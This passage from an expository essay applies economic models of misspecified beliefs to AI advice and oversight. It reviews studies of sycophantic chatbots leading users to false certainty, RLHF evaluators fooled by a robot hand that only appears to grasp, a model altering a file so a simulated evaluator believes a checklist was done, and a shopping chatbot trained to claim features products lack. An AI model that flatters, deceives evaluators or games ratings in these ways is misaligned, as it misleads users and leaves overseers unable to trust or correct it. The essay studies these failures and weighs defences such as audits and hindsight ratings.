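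The seller who can charge 2 or 10 faces a similar risk. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's version of her problem, the population can settle on charging 2 in 35 cases out of 36. Sellers who consider a slightly wider range of demand lines mostly see sales at the low price, and those sales are higher than the old model predicts. They conclude that demand is stronger at every price, so they charge 10 and earn 20 on average instead of 68. If the population charged the low price less than about 97% of the time, the same sellers would conclude that customers are more sensitive to price. They would then always charge 2, the best choice, and their model would spread.

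A self-confirming equilibrium resists every change of this kind, because the old model already explains everything people see. In some other equilibria, newcomers with a broader model can change the outcome even if they earn less. Their unusual choices produce new data, which may show people with the old model that another action is better.

In a population of owners who all used the same consultant, those who kept a separate record for large contracts would soon stop following him on those and avoid the $40,000 losses, so their model would spread. Owners who moved only to 91% for routine contracts and 81% for large ones would still follow all his advice and earn no more than the others, so their model would have no advantage.

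## Do AI systems leave their users and overseers with stable mistakes?

A receiver is someone who takes advice from an AI system, and an overseer is someone who rates its behavior during training. Both will make lasting mistakes if they have a wrong model of AI and feedback doesn't correct it. Whether AI systems deliberately exploit these mistakes is a separate question. The evidence is strongest that people have wrong models of AI and weakest that AI systems exploit mistakes deliberately.

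### A chatbot that agrees

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest formal match to the theory. It addresses why some people become certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot. One accountant, for example, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Many people blame sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to answer in ways that validate the user's stated view.

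In the model, a user and a chatbot discuss a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe. They are, but the user starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, which she draws at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
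3. The chatbot reports one fact. In a share π of its replies, it gives whatever report best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if that report is false. In the rest, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

A naive user is certain that the chatbot is impartial, so π is zero in her model. Each report therefore changes her odds by a factor of 1.5.

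Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π and counted how often the naive user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. With an impartial chatbot, this happens less than 1% of the time because it takes a very unlucky run of facts. The rate rises with π and reaches one half when every reply is sycophantic. The replies then contain no information about vaccines, and the user is as likely to become certain of the false answer as of the true one.

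A chatbot that reports only true facts misleads fewer naive users, but it still misleads some. A fully sycophantic chatbot, like the manager whose signals were right 60% of the time, can make 64% of its reports support a user who says vaccines are dangerous. She would expect 60% of the reports to support her if vaccines were dangerous and 40% if they were safe. Certainty that they are dangerous best fits the reports that her own statements produce, so it is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

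Certainty that vaccines are safe is also an equilibrium, and the tipping point between it and certainty that they are unsafe is a 29% belief that they are safe. Below 29%, further reports move a user away from the truth on average. A user who starts at 50% falls below the tipping point once she has heard three more reports against safety than for it. With these figures, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure that vaccines are unsafe without ever hearing a false statement.

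Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to learn how often it is. She becomes certain of the false answer in less than 2% of conversations, whatever the value of π, so almost all of the naive user's errors come from her wrong model of the chatbot. The informed user's remaining errors resemble those of the judge who faced the prosecutor. Because her beliefs are Bayes-plausible, her chance of false certainty, averaged over the values of π she considers possible, can't exceed about 1%.

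The informed user does worse when the chatbot can report only true facts than when it can invent them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is harder to detect in selected facts than in invented ones. The figures above support this: a user who is already sure that vaccines are dangerous expects 60% of reports to agree with her and sees 64%. Even if her rival model were exactly right, she would need nearly 900 replies before the Bayes factor in its favor reached 20.

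This chatbot has no information about whether vaccines are safe and isn't designed to convince users of any particular view. If the user changed her mind, it would support her new opinion. But its agreement does more harm than random error would, leading 50% of naive users to the same false certainty within 100 rounds, compared with about 23% for a chatbot that invented its reports at random.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that the user hears about vaccines only from the chatbot. If she also came across facts elsewhere, each as reliable as the chatbot's, her false certainty would stop being stable once she met more than 1.4 of them for every reply from the truthful chatbot, or more than five for every reply from the one that invents evidence. Most people probably hear enough about vaccines elsewhere for this to happen, but someone who spends hours a day discussing a private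 theory with a chatbot may not come across enough outside facts about it.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar theoretical result and tests it on 557 people. Participants had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but it is easy to guess a narrower rule, such as "increasing by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence and stated a hypothesis, and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences.

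| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a list | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% |
| With instructions only to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

The chatbot without special instructions did as badly as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. However, three rounds are too few to show that a mistake is stable. The experiment also didn't vary what participants believed about the chatbot, so it can't show how much of the error came from their having a wrong model of the chatbot.

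### Evaluators who misjudge what they see

Overseers' mistakes can affect the AI system itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare an AI system's behavior, and training makes the behavior they prefer more common. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like the hand was grasping it.

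Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, point out that even this feedback is informative if the developers know what the evaluator believed. She thought she saw a grasp and approved, so she values grasping. In their theory, behavior has features, and the evaluator's rating depends on the features she believes are present:

rating = Σ (how strongly she believes a feature is present) × (how much she values it), summed over the features

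Suppose an evaluator rates computer programs by whether they work and whether they pass their tests. She gives 10 points to programs that she believes do both and 0 to programs that she believes do neither. She may value only working programs or only passed tests, and developers could never tell which from more ratings of the same kind. But if she also gives 0 to a program that she believes passes its tests without working, then a working program must be worth all 10 points to her. This inference holds even if she was wrong about that program, as long as the developers know what she believed.

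Lang and Forré prove that the ratings identify what she wants if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed in. Here, a program that works but fails its tests is the first combination minus the third. The condition is not met if she has never believed that a program could have one of the two features without the other.

The developers also need to know her beliefs, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify these exactly. They show that a more flexible model of her beliefs is enough, provided that it can represent all the values and ratings the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large AI systems, but their work is theoretical. Developers who ignore her beliefs, and treat each rating as a judgment of what the AI system really did, have a wrong model of the evaluator.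 More ratings would make them more confident in the mistaken conclusion that she likes the hand being placed in front of the ball.

An evaluator's preferences also depend on what she believes an AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. An evaluator who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the car trained on her preference turns out to be clumsy, it takes the short road and drives off the cliff.

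To test whether such beliefs affect ratings, the researchers showed some participants a video of a car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The researchers excluded many people for failing attention checks, which left 46 per group, and analyzed only the answers people were extremely confident about.

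Dandekar and colleagues also give an upper bound on the harm such beliefs can do. In a simple setting with error-free ratings, suppose the evaluator misjudges the value of one action by δ. The trained system then loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now. If γ is 0.9, a one-point misjudgment causes a loss of at most 10 points. In their simulations, accurate beliefs usually, but not always, gave the best results. When the agent made random moves 10% of the time, simulated evaluators who assumed it made none trained it to score 3.1, compared with 1.5 for those who knew the true rate.

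### What people expect AI to be good at

The most direct evidence of wrong models comes from asking people to predict what an AI system will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 Americans to make nine economic choices and then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. When dividing 100 tokens with a stranger, participants gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. They bet 32 tokens on a gamble and predicted 36, but the AI bet 12. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI, so the more generous ones expected it to be more generous.

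He and colleagues show that a user with this misconception can be worse off when AI improves. Suppose she loses the square of the distance between the action taken and her ideal one. Her usual rule of thumb gives her an average loss of 100, and studying the problem would leave her worse off than that. An AI system is always off by 22, but she perceives only half its error. She expects to lose 11² = 121 by using it, so she doesn't. A new version is off by only 18. She now expects to lose 9² = 81, so she lets it decide and loses 18² = 324.

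Users who saw those losses might learn from them, but the participants received no feedback during the experiment, so it provides little evidence about whether the misconception lasts. More frequent users of AI were no better at predicting its behavior, though everyday use may rarely show anyone how an AI system would split money with a stranger.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave people feedback. They suspected that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who fail a math problem, participants lowered their forecast of ChatGPT's success by about 3 points. ChatGPT's actual success on these problems was unrelated to how hard people found them.

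This misconception can produce a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Suppose a manager assigns two kinds of problem to people or to an AI system. She assumes that the AI's odds of success are some fixed multiple of a human's odds on every problem, which is a common way to model test results. Using the success rates from Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, if she gives all the problems to the AI, the multiple that fits best is about 2.5:

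| Problems | Humans succeed | AI succeeds | She believes the AI succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school level | 78% | 66% | 90% |
| High-school level | 23% | 66% | 42% |

Her two estimates average 66%, exactly the overall success rate she sees. She thinks the AI beats humans at both kinds of problem and keeps using it for both, although humans are better at the easy ones.

She can't settle on the best arrangement either, which is to use the AI only for the hard problems. If she did, she would see it solve 66% of them, compared with 23% for humans, and would expect it to solve about 96% of the easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that using AI for only one kind of problem is never an equilibrium for someone who fully projects human difficulty onto it. Not using AI at all is always an equilibrium, because she then sees no evidence about it.

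In the experiment, each participant assigned 60 problems and saw after each one whether the chosen solver had succeeded. Half of the participants worked with an AI called "Morgan", which had a human-like logo, and the other half worked with a "black box". At the end, 34% of the Morgan group assigned every problem to the AI, compared with 15% of the black box group. The best choice was to assign only the hard problems to the AI, which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

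This is some of the best evidence that feedback can leave people with a wrong model of AI, but it is limited. The two groups had only 59 and 58 people. An earlier sample of 309 also showed fewer people giving everything to the black box, but it did not show more people making the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems people find hard, so they stated the problems' school level in the second sample.

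Even in the "Morgan" group, most people learned the right answer. Some of the others may have had too little data. A participant who split the 30 easy problems evenly between humans and the AI would have about a 30% chance of seeing the AI do at least as well. The mistake also reduced performance only slightly, since giving everything to the AI solved 66% of problems, compared with 72% for the best arrangement.

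An older experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), had a similar result. Its participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely related, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

Wrong models can also make people trust AI too little, and that error may be harder to correct. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some real answers from a parenting chatbot, including two useless ones. For some participants, the useless answers were mistakes a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the question was which brand to buy. For others, they were stranger, such as recommending a brand of baby food. The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the humanlike ones did, and 39% of those who saw them asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.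 Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, but people who turn it down won't discover this, just as the buyers who stopped trusting an honest seller never saw the evidence that would have changed their minds.

### Weeks of use and a longer loop

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) divided 1,364 Americans into four groups. For three weeks, three of the groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the fourth used none. Users of the sycophantic chatbot became no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one, and no less intellectually humble. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly. If sycophancy made most users steadily more certain, an experiment of a few weeks should show it.

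This is good evidence against a general slide into false certainty, but it doesn't rule out rare cases. If one user in a thousand were affected, a group of about 340 would probably contain none. The researchers also cleared the chatbot's memory after each conversation. And personal dilemmas seldom have a known right answer to measure mistakes against.

The sycophantic chatbot did affect where people turned for advice, and its users were almost as inclined to consult it as to consult friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). These effects could matter in the long run because friends and family can correct users' mistakes. But the study did not detect a change in how much time users of the sycophantic chatbot spent with other people.

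Sycophancy seems to slow the correction of mistakes on questions that have right answers. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices used a chatbot to solve problems and took a quiz before and after. A less sycophantic version changed more of their wrong beliefs to neutral or correct ones. The experiment was too short to show whether the remaining errors would last.

Few studies follow people long enough to show whether their mistakes are stable. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to a chatbot for three weeks and checked on them four weeks later. It notes that earlier studies of this kind ran for three to five weeks. The seaweed farmers, by contrast, had overlooked pod size for 18 years. A study lasting a few weeks can show that a mistake has survived some feedback, but not that it would survive years of feedback.

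Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider a slower process that involves many users. An AI system learns from its users' opinions and passes them on in its answers. Each user takes the answers as independent evidence, so she counts her own opinion again without realizing it. Let n be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the system gives to each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives to its answers, where 1 means full trust. Everyone learns the truth if

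n · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

Above that threshold, the probability that users ever settle on the truth is zero. With 100 users, both weights need only be slightly above 0.1 to cross it. Users keep making their own observations, but these add up steadily while the recycled opinions grow exponentially.

The model assumes that trust stays fixed, no matter how large the group is or how poor the answers are. Qiu and colleagues note that it doesn't account for people checking facts or for AI systems getting some of their abilities from sources other than human opinion. A system that learned from experiments or computer-checked proofs, for instance, would bring in evidence that its users hadn't supplied.

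To look for the loop in practice, Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. On moral, political and religious subjects, the range of ideas in users' messages narrowed over time with GPT-4 but widened with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were significant. Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and people who write about a narrower range of ideas aren't necessarily wrong about them.

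### Agreement without a plan

An AI system can cause any of these mistakes without setting out to. A simpler explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely to say that it understood them and was easy to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised the objectivity of its advice. Training on such preferences makes agreement more common, even if nothing in the system represents the user's mistakes.

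An AI system can mislead an overseer by agreeing with her when she tries to correct it. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six AI models, all now outdated, whether hotel reviews were genuine, and then told them that their answers were wrong. Their average accuracy fell from 60% to 54%. If an overseer challenges a correct answer, the system may confirm her mistake. But giving in is a poor strategy for an advisor who wants to exploit her later. The advisors in the 20-round game did best by telling the truth until the round that mattered most.

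Some results come closer to deception. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which a language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator would believe it had completed a checklist. In another, models trained on human feedback led people with limited time or expertise to overrate their answers and programs. These results show that rewarding approval can teach models to earn it by misleading people. A system might learn to exploit an evaluator's blind spots without planning to, through trial and error in training, much as the prosecutor found the judge's bias.

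The exploiter can also be a person. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a developer could show evaluators only an AI system's successes to steer their ratings toward a result the developer prefers.

To show that an AI system itself deliberately exploits people, researchers would need to find one that adapts to what a particular person fails to consider. For example, it might mislead only the users who never check a certain kind of answer, just as the consultant gave bad advice only on the contracts that the owner didn't track separately.

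## What protects a receiver whose model may be wrong?

A useful protection has to work before the owner finds out what is wrong with her view of the consultant, because once she knew, she would correct it. Sometimes the evidence is enough to protect her. In Bird and Frug's law of large numbers, the advisor can't hide the truth if his possible reports differ enough from one state to another. Otherwise the receiver has to protect herself, and she can start by relying less on her model.

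### Learning from payoffs

A receiver can learn without any model of the advisor by recording what each of her actions would have earned. Her regret is what the best single action would have earned over the whole period minus what she earned. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews rules that make average regret shrink toward zero whatever the other side does.

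A receiver who always chooses the action with the best record can still be exploited, because an opponent can predict her choice. In an example from *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023), a receiver guesses whether a state is good or bad, and the advisor wants her to be wrong. He attaches a particular message to about half of the rounds, chosen so that good and bad states alternate among them. When she has seen equally many good and bad states with that message, she guesses at random. When she has seen one more good state than bad, she guesses good, and the next state is bad. She is wrong in three quarters of these rounds and half of the others, or 5/8 of all rounds.

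A receiver can avoid this by randomizing with exponential weights, a rule that chooses each action with a probability that grows with the total payoff it would have earned so far. Hartline shows that with k actions, n rounds and payoffs between 0 and h, her average regret is at most 2h√(ln k / n). With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 2% of the range of payoffs.

But an advisor can still exploit a receiver with low regret, as Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, prove. In a simplified version of their example, the advisor knows each day whether a stock will rise or fall, which are equally likely. The receiver has three options:

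- buy the stock, which earns 1 if it rises and loses 1 if it falls
- bet against it, which earns 0.1 if it falls and loses 1 if it rises
- stay out, which earns nothing

The advisor gains 2 if she stays out of a rising stock and loses 2 if she stays out of a falling one. For each message, she chooses the action that would have earned the most after that message so far. He tells the truth for 200 days and then reverses his messages for another 200:

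| Days | Message | Stock | What she does | Her payoff | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | "Fall" | Falls | Bets against it | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | "Rise" | Rises | Buys | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | "Fall" | Rises | Bets against it | −10 | 0 |
| 90 | "Fall" | Rises | Stays out | 0 | 180 |
| 100 | "Rise" | Falls | Buys | −100 | 0 |

After the reversal, ten losses wipe out what the receiver earned by betting against the stock. Buying after the message "fall" would have lost 100 while the sender was honest, and recovering that loss takes another 100 days, so she stays out of the market. She earns nothing in total, but her regret is zero because no fixed response to either message would have earned more. The sender earns 0.45 a day, compared with close to 0.5 in Lin and Chen's version. Exponential weights would not protect her, because it also nearly always picks the action with clearly the best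 record.

Swap regret detects the problem by measuring how much better the receiver would have done if she had replaced each action, every time she used it, with the best substitute. On the 90 days when she stayed out, buying would have earned 90, so her swap regret is 90. Hartline describes Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's method for turning any low-regret rule into one with low swap regret.

Lin and Chen compare the advisor's average payoff with U*, the most he could get by committing to a reporting rule that the receiver fully understands. In the stock example U* is zero, because she would stay out only if she thought a rise no more likely than a fall. Over T rounds, they prove:

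- If her total regret is at most R, he can get at least U* minus a term proportional to √(R/T), without changing his reporting rule.
- If her total swap regret is at most S, he can get at most U* plus a term proportional to S/T, even if he knows her learning rule and changes his own every round.
- If she simply favors the actions with the best average record, he can sometimes get much more than U*.

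The example of the judge and the prosecutor shows why low swap regret limits how often the prosecutor can win a conviction. Suppose the judge scores 1 for each right verdict and convicts a share q of defendants. Only 30% of defendants are guilty, so she convicts innocent people in at least q − 0.3 of all cases. If she had acquitted everyone she convicted, she would have gained at least q − 0.3 from the innocent and lost at most 0.3 from the guilty, so her average score would have risen by at least q − 0.6. This gain can't exceed her average swap regret, so if that regret is 0.01, she convicts at most 61% of defendants.

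If the judge has zero swap regret, the prosecutor can still win convictions in up to 60% of cases, the same maximum as with a judge who understood him. When there are only two verdicts, low ordinary regret gives the judge the same protection, but with three or more actions it may not.

The ceiling can also fail if the receiver has private information, as bidders in an auction do, and it may not hold for a group of receivers. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) consider sellers whose pricing algorithms learn on the same online marketplace. Even if each seller has low swap regret, the marketplace's owner may gain by manipulating them together. They construct algorithms that prevent this, but these must compute a Nash equilibrium among the sellers in each round. They prove that no fast method can work in every game unless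 a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

### What low regret leaves out

The owner could use a low-regret rule to decide whether to follow or ignore her consultant. Following him on 100 typical contracts loses her $391,000, so she would learn to ignore him completely. If she used a separate rule for each size of contract, she would ignore him only on the large ones. She could do this without understanding him, but she would have to record each contract's size.

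Learning this way could be expensive. Her payoffs range from a loss of $40,000 to a gain of $10,000. After 100 contracts, Hartline's bound limits her average regret to about $8,300 per contract, more than the $3,910 she would lose by always following the consultant. After 10,000 contracts the bound falls to about $830, but a few large losses might have bankrupted her long before then.

The basic guarantee assumes that today's action doesn't affect later payoffs, so it doesn't cover bankruptcy or other irreversible harm. It also assumes that the receiver sees what every action would have earned. Other versions need only the payoff of the action she took, but they require her to keep trying every action. No version helps an overseer who approves a computer program and never learns that it has a hidden flaw.

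Regret is also calculated as if the advisor's behavior were fixed. If ignoring a few recommendations would have made the advisor more honest, the receiver's regret doesn't include what she lost by following them.

### Ratings after the outcome

People usually rate an AI system's answer before they know how well it served them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings given later would train a more honest advisor. In its main setting, a customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and a shopping chatbot could see which of three products had it, but the customer couldn't.

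A larger AI model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations with the chatbot. In ordinary training, it chose the better conversation immediately after the purchase decision. In hindsight training, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as discovering that the television lacked 8K. Under ordinary training, the chatbot learned to claim features that products didn't have, and satisfaction rose while the real benefit to customers fell below zero.

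The researchers then tested chatbots trained in both ways on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

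The real benefit is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and at most 1 for buying a suitable product, with a lower value if a cheaper one would have been enough. Immediate satisfaction ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so no one could have told from them which chatbot was misleading people.

Simulated outcomes can work because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't improve them by exaggerating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate. But if the simulation omits a flaw, such as a television that breaks after two years, training gives the chatbot no reason to mention it. The people who bought nothing also didn't learn anything about the products they turned down, so their later ratings could not reveal whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

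### Checking each kind of case

The owner would do better to check a random sample of large contracts and another of routine ones, and to keep the two sets of results separate. Seeing more outcomes from the same mix of contracts would only make her surer that the consultant is 90% reliable.

Checking each kind of contract separately matters most when the dangerous kind is rare. If only one contract in 1,000 were large, 300 checks chosen at random from all contracts would have a 74% chance of including no large ones. The choice within each kind should also be random, so the consultant can't be honest only when he expects a check. If he were wrong about half of the large contracts, he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten random checks of them.

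This method depends on sorting contracts into the right kinds. Sorting them by the suppliers' home towns, for example, would not help. The owner could instead choose which contracts to check with probability proportional to the money at stake, as auditors sometimes do. About 92% of her checks would then fall on large contracts, even if she had never suspected that size affected his advice. If she still assumed he was equally reliable on all contracts, she would put his reliability at about 8% and ignore him. That would cost her $100 on each routine contract but save her $40,000 on each large one.

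### Noticing that something is wrong

Ba's receiver keeps her model until a particular rival explains the data better. A test of absolute fit needs no rival, because it measures only how surprising the data would be if her own model were true. The owner expects bad advice on one large contract in ten. If the advice on the first three is all bad, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under her model, she has enough reason to suspect the model. But a test of the total number of mistakes would not detect the problem.

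Some harmful models, such as the overconfident manager's, pass every such test. A test may also reject a harmless model. Nearly every model is at least slightly wrong, so with enough data, a sensitive test would reject almost all of them.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If a correct model has a 5% chance of failing a test each month, it has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in five years. Requiring stronger evidence to reject the model would cause fewer false alarms, but a real problem would take longer to detect.

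*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) tests this defense in simulations of a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a proposer offers the receiver a share of one unit of money, and if she refuses, both get nothing. She thinks he either makes offers at random or wants to keep a minimum share for himself. A proposer of the second kind starts with a low offer and raises it when she refuses, so refusing can earn her more. Refusing a random proposer doesn't improve his later offers, so she accepts whatever he offers.

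The real proposer can predict how she reasons. He opens with a generous offer, which convinces her that he is random, and then makes low offers, which she accepts. Bayes' rule doesn't correct her, because a random proposer is as likely to produce this sequence as any other. A test of absolute fit could reveal her mistake. If offers ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, a random proposer would have about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of making 11 offers in a row of 0.2 or less.

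Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two tests. One checks whether her total earnings are within the range she should expect. The other compresses the list of offers with a standard computer program and checks whether it shrinks by an unusual amount, as a repetitive list would. If the offers fit none of the types of proposer she considers, she refuses everything from then on. This hurts her too, but it gives the proposer a reason to avoid offers that would trigger the refusals.

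The proposer knew exactly how the tests worked and adapted to them. He still pretended to be random, but he had to vary his offers and make them more generous. The tests cut the ratio of his earnings to hers by more than 40%.

Strict test settings also led the receiver to reject proposers who really were random, which lowered her earnings. Alon and colleagues report this loss but not how often false alarms occurred. No setting was best against every proposer, and the receiver can't tune the tests on examples of a deceiver she can't imagine. These early results come from small games with simulated players, so they don't show how often such an alarm would be right about a real advisor.

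### Acting cautiously on a doubtful model

A receiver who suspects that her model is wrong but doesn't know how can still choose actions that would do little harm if it were. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) studies people who have a set of models and fear that none of them is correct. With a single model q, one way to express this caution is

value of an action = the minimum over p of [expected payoff under p + λ · KL(p‖q)]

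She considers every alternative distribution p, including ones she has no theory for, but adds a penalty for each one's distance from her own model. The smaller λ is, the more seriously she takes the alternatives.

Suppose the owner still believes the consultant is 90% reliable, and her λ is $5,000. Following him on a routine contract is worth about $48 to her instead of $50, so she follows him. Following him on a large contract is worth about −$28,500 instead of $5,000, so she doesn't. She would make the same decisions with any λ between about $330 and $33,000. Caution protects her on large contracts because she has much more to lose on them, although she hasn't discovered that his advice on them is bad. If he were 90% reliable on both kinds of contract, her caution would cost her an average of $5,000 per large contract.

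The economist Giacomo Lanzani studied a dynamic version in which a person becomes more cautious as her models fit the data worse. The owner would become more cautious only if she recorded the size of each contract, because otherwise her model fits her records perfectly.

An advisor could also exploit a receiver whose caution depends on how well her model has fit past data. In the 20-round game, the four true messages did not surprise the coarse receiver, so her caution would have been low just before the decisive lie. A fixed amount of caution, applied when stakes are large, would help her more. A nearly correct model can still be unsafe. In an example from Jin, an arbitrarily small error in a learner's model changes which explanation she eventually settles on.

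### Experiments that she can interpret

Esponda and Pouzo point out that experimenting, the obvious remedy for untested beliefs, may never correct the beliefs of someone whose model is wrong. The result of an experiment can change her mind only in ways her model allows.

Suppose the owner's records show that the consultant was right on 90 of 100 contracts, but don't give the contracts' sizes. She then asks for his advice on ten large contracts without acting on it, and he is wrong on all ten. He has now been right 90 times out of 110, so under her model she lowers her estimate of his reliability to 82%. That is still above the 80% she requires, so she follows his advice on the next large contract and loses $40,000.

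If she had started with even a 1% suspicion that his reliability on large contracts was a separate figure, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, the same ten results would have made her more than 99.99% sure that it was separate. She would then have stopped following his advice on large contracts.

A warning can add such a possibility to a receiver's model. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic rarely became certain of something false. But the warning has to be about the right possibility. If someone had told the owner only that her consultant might favor suppliers from his home town, she could have run the same trial and still lost the $40,000.
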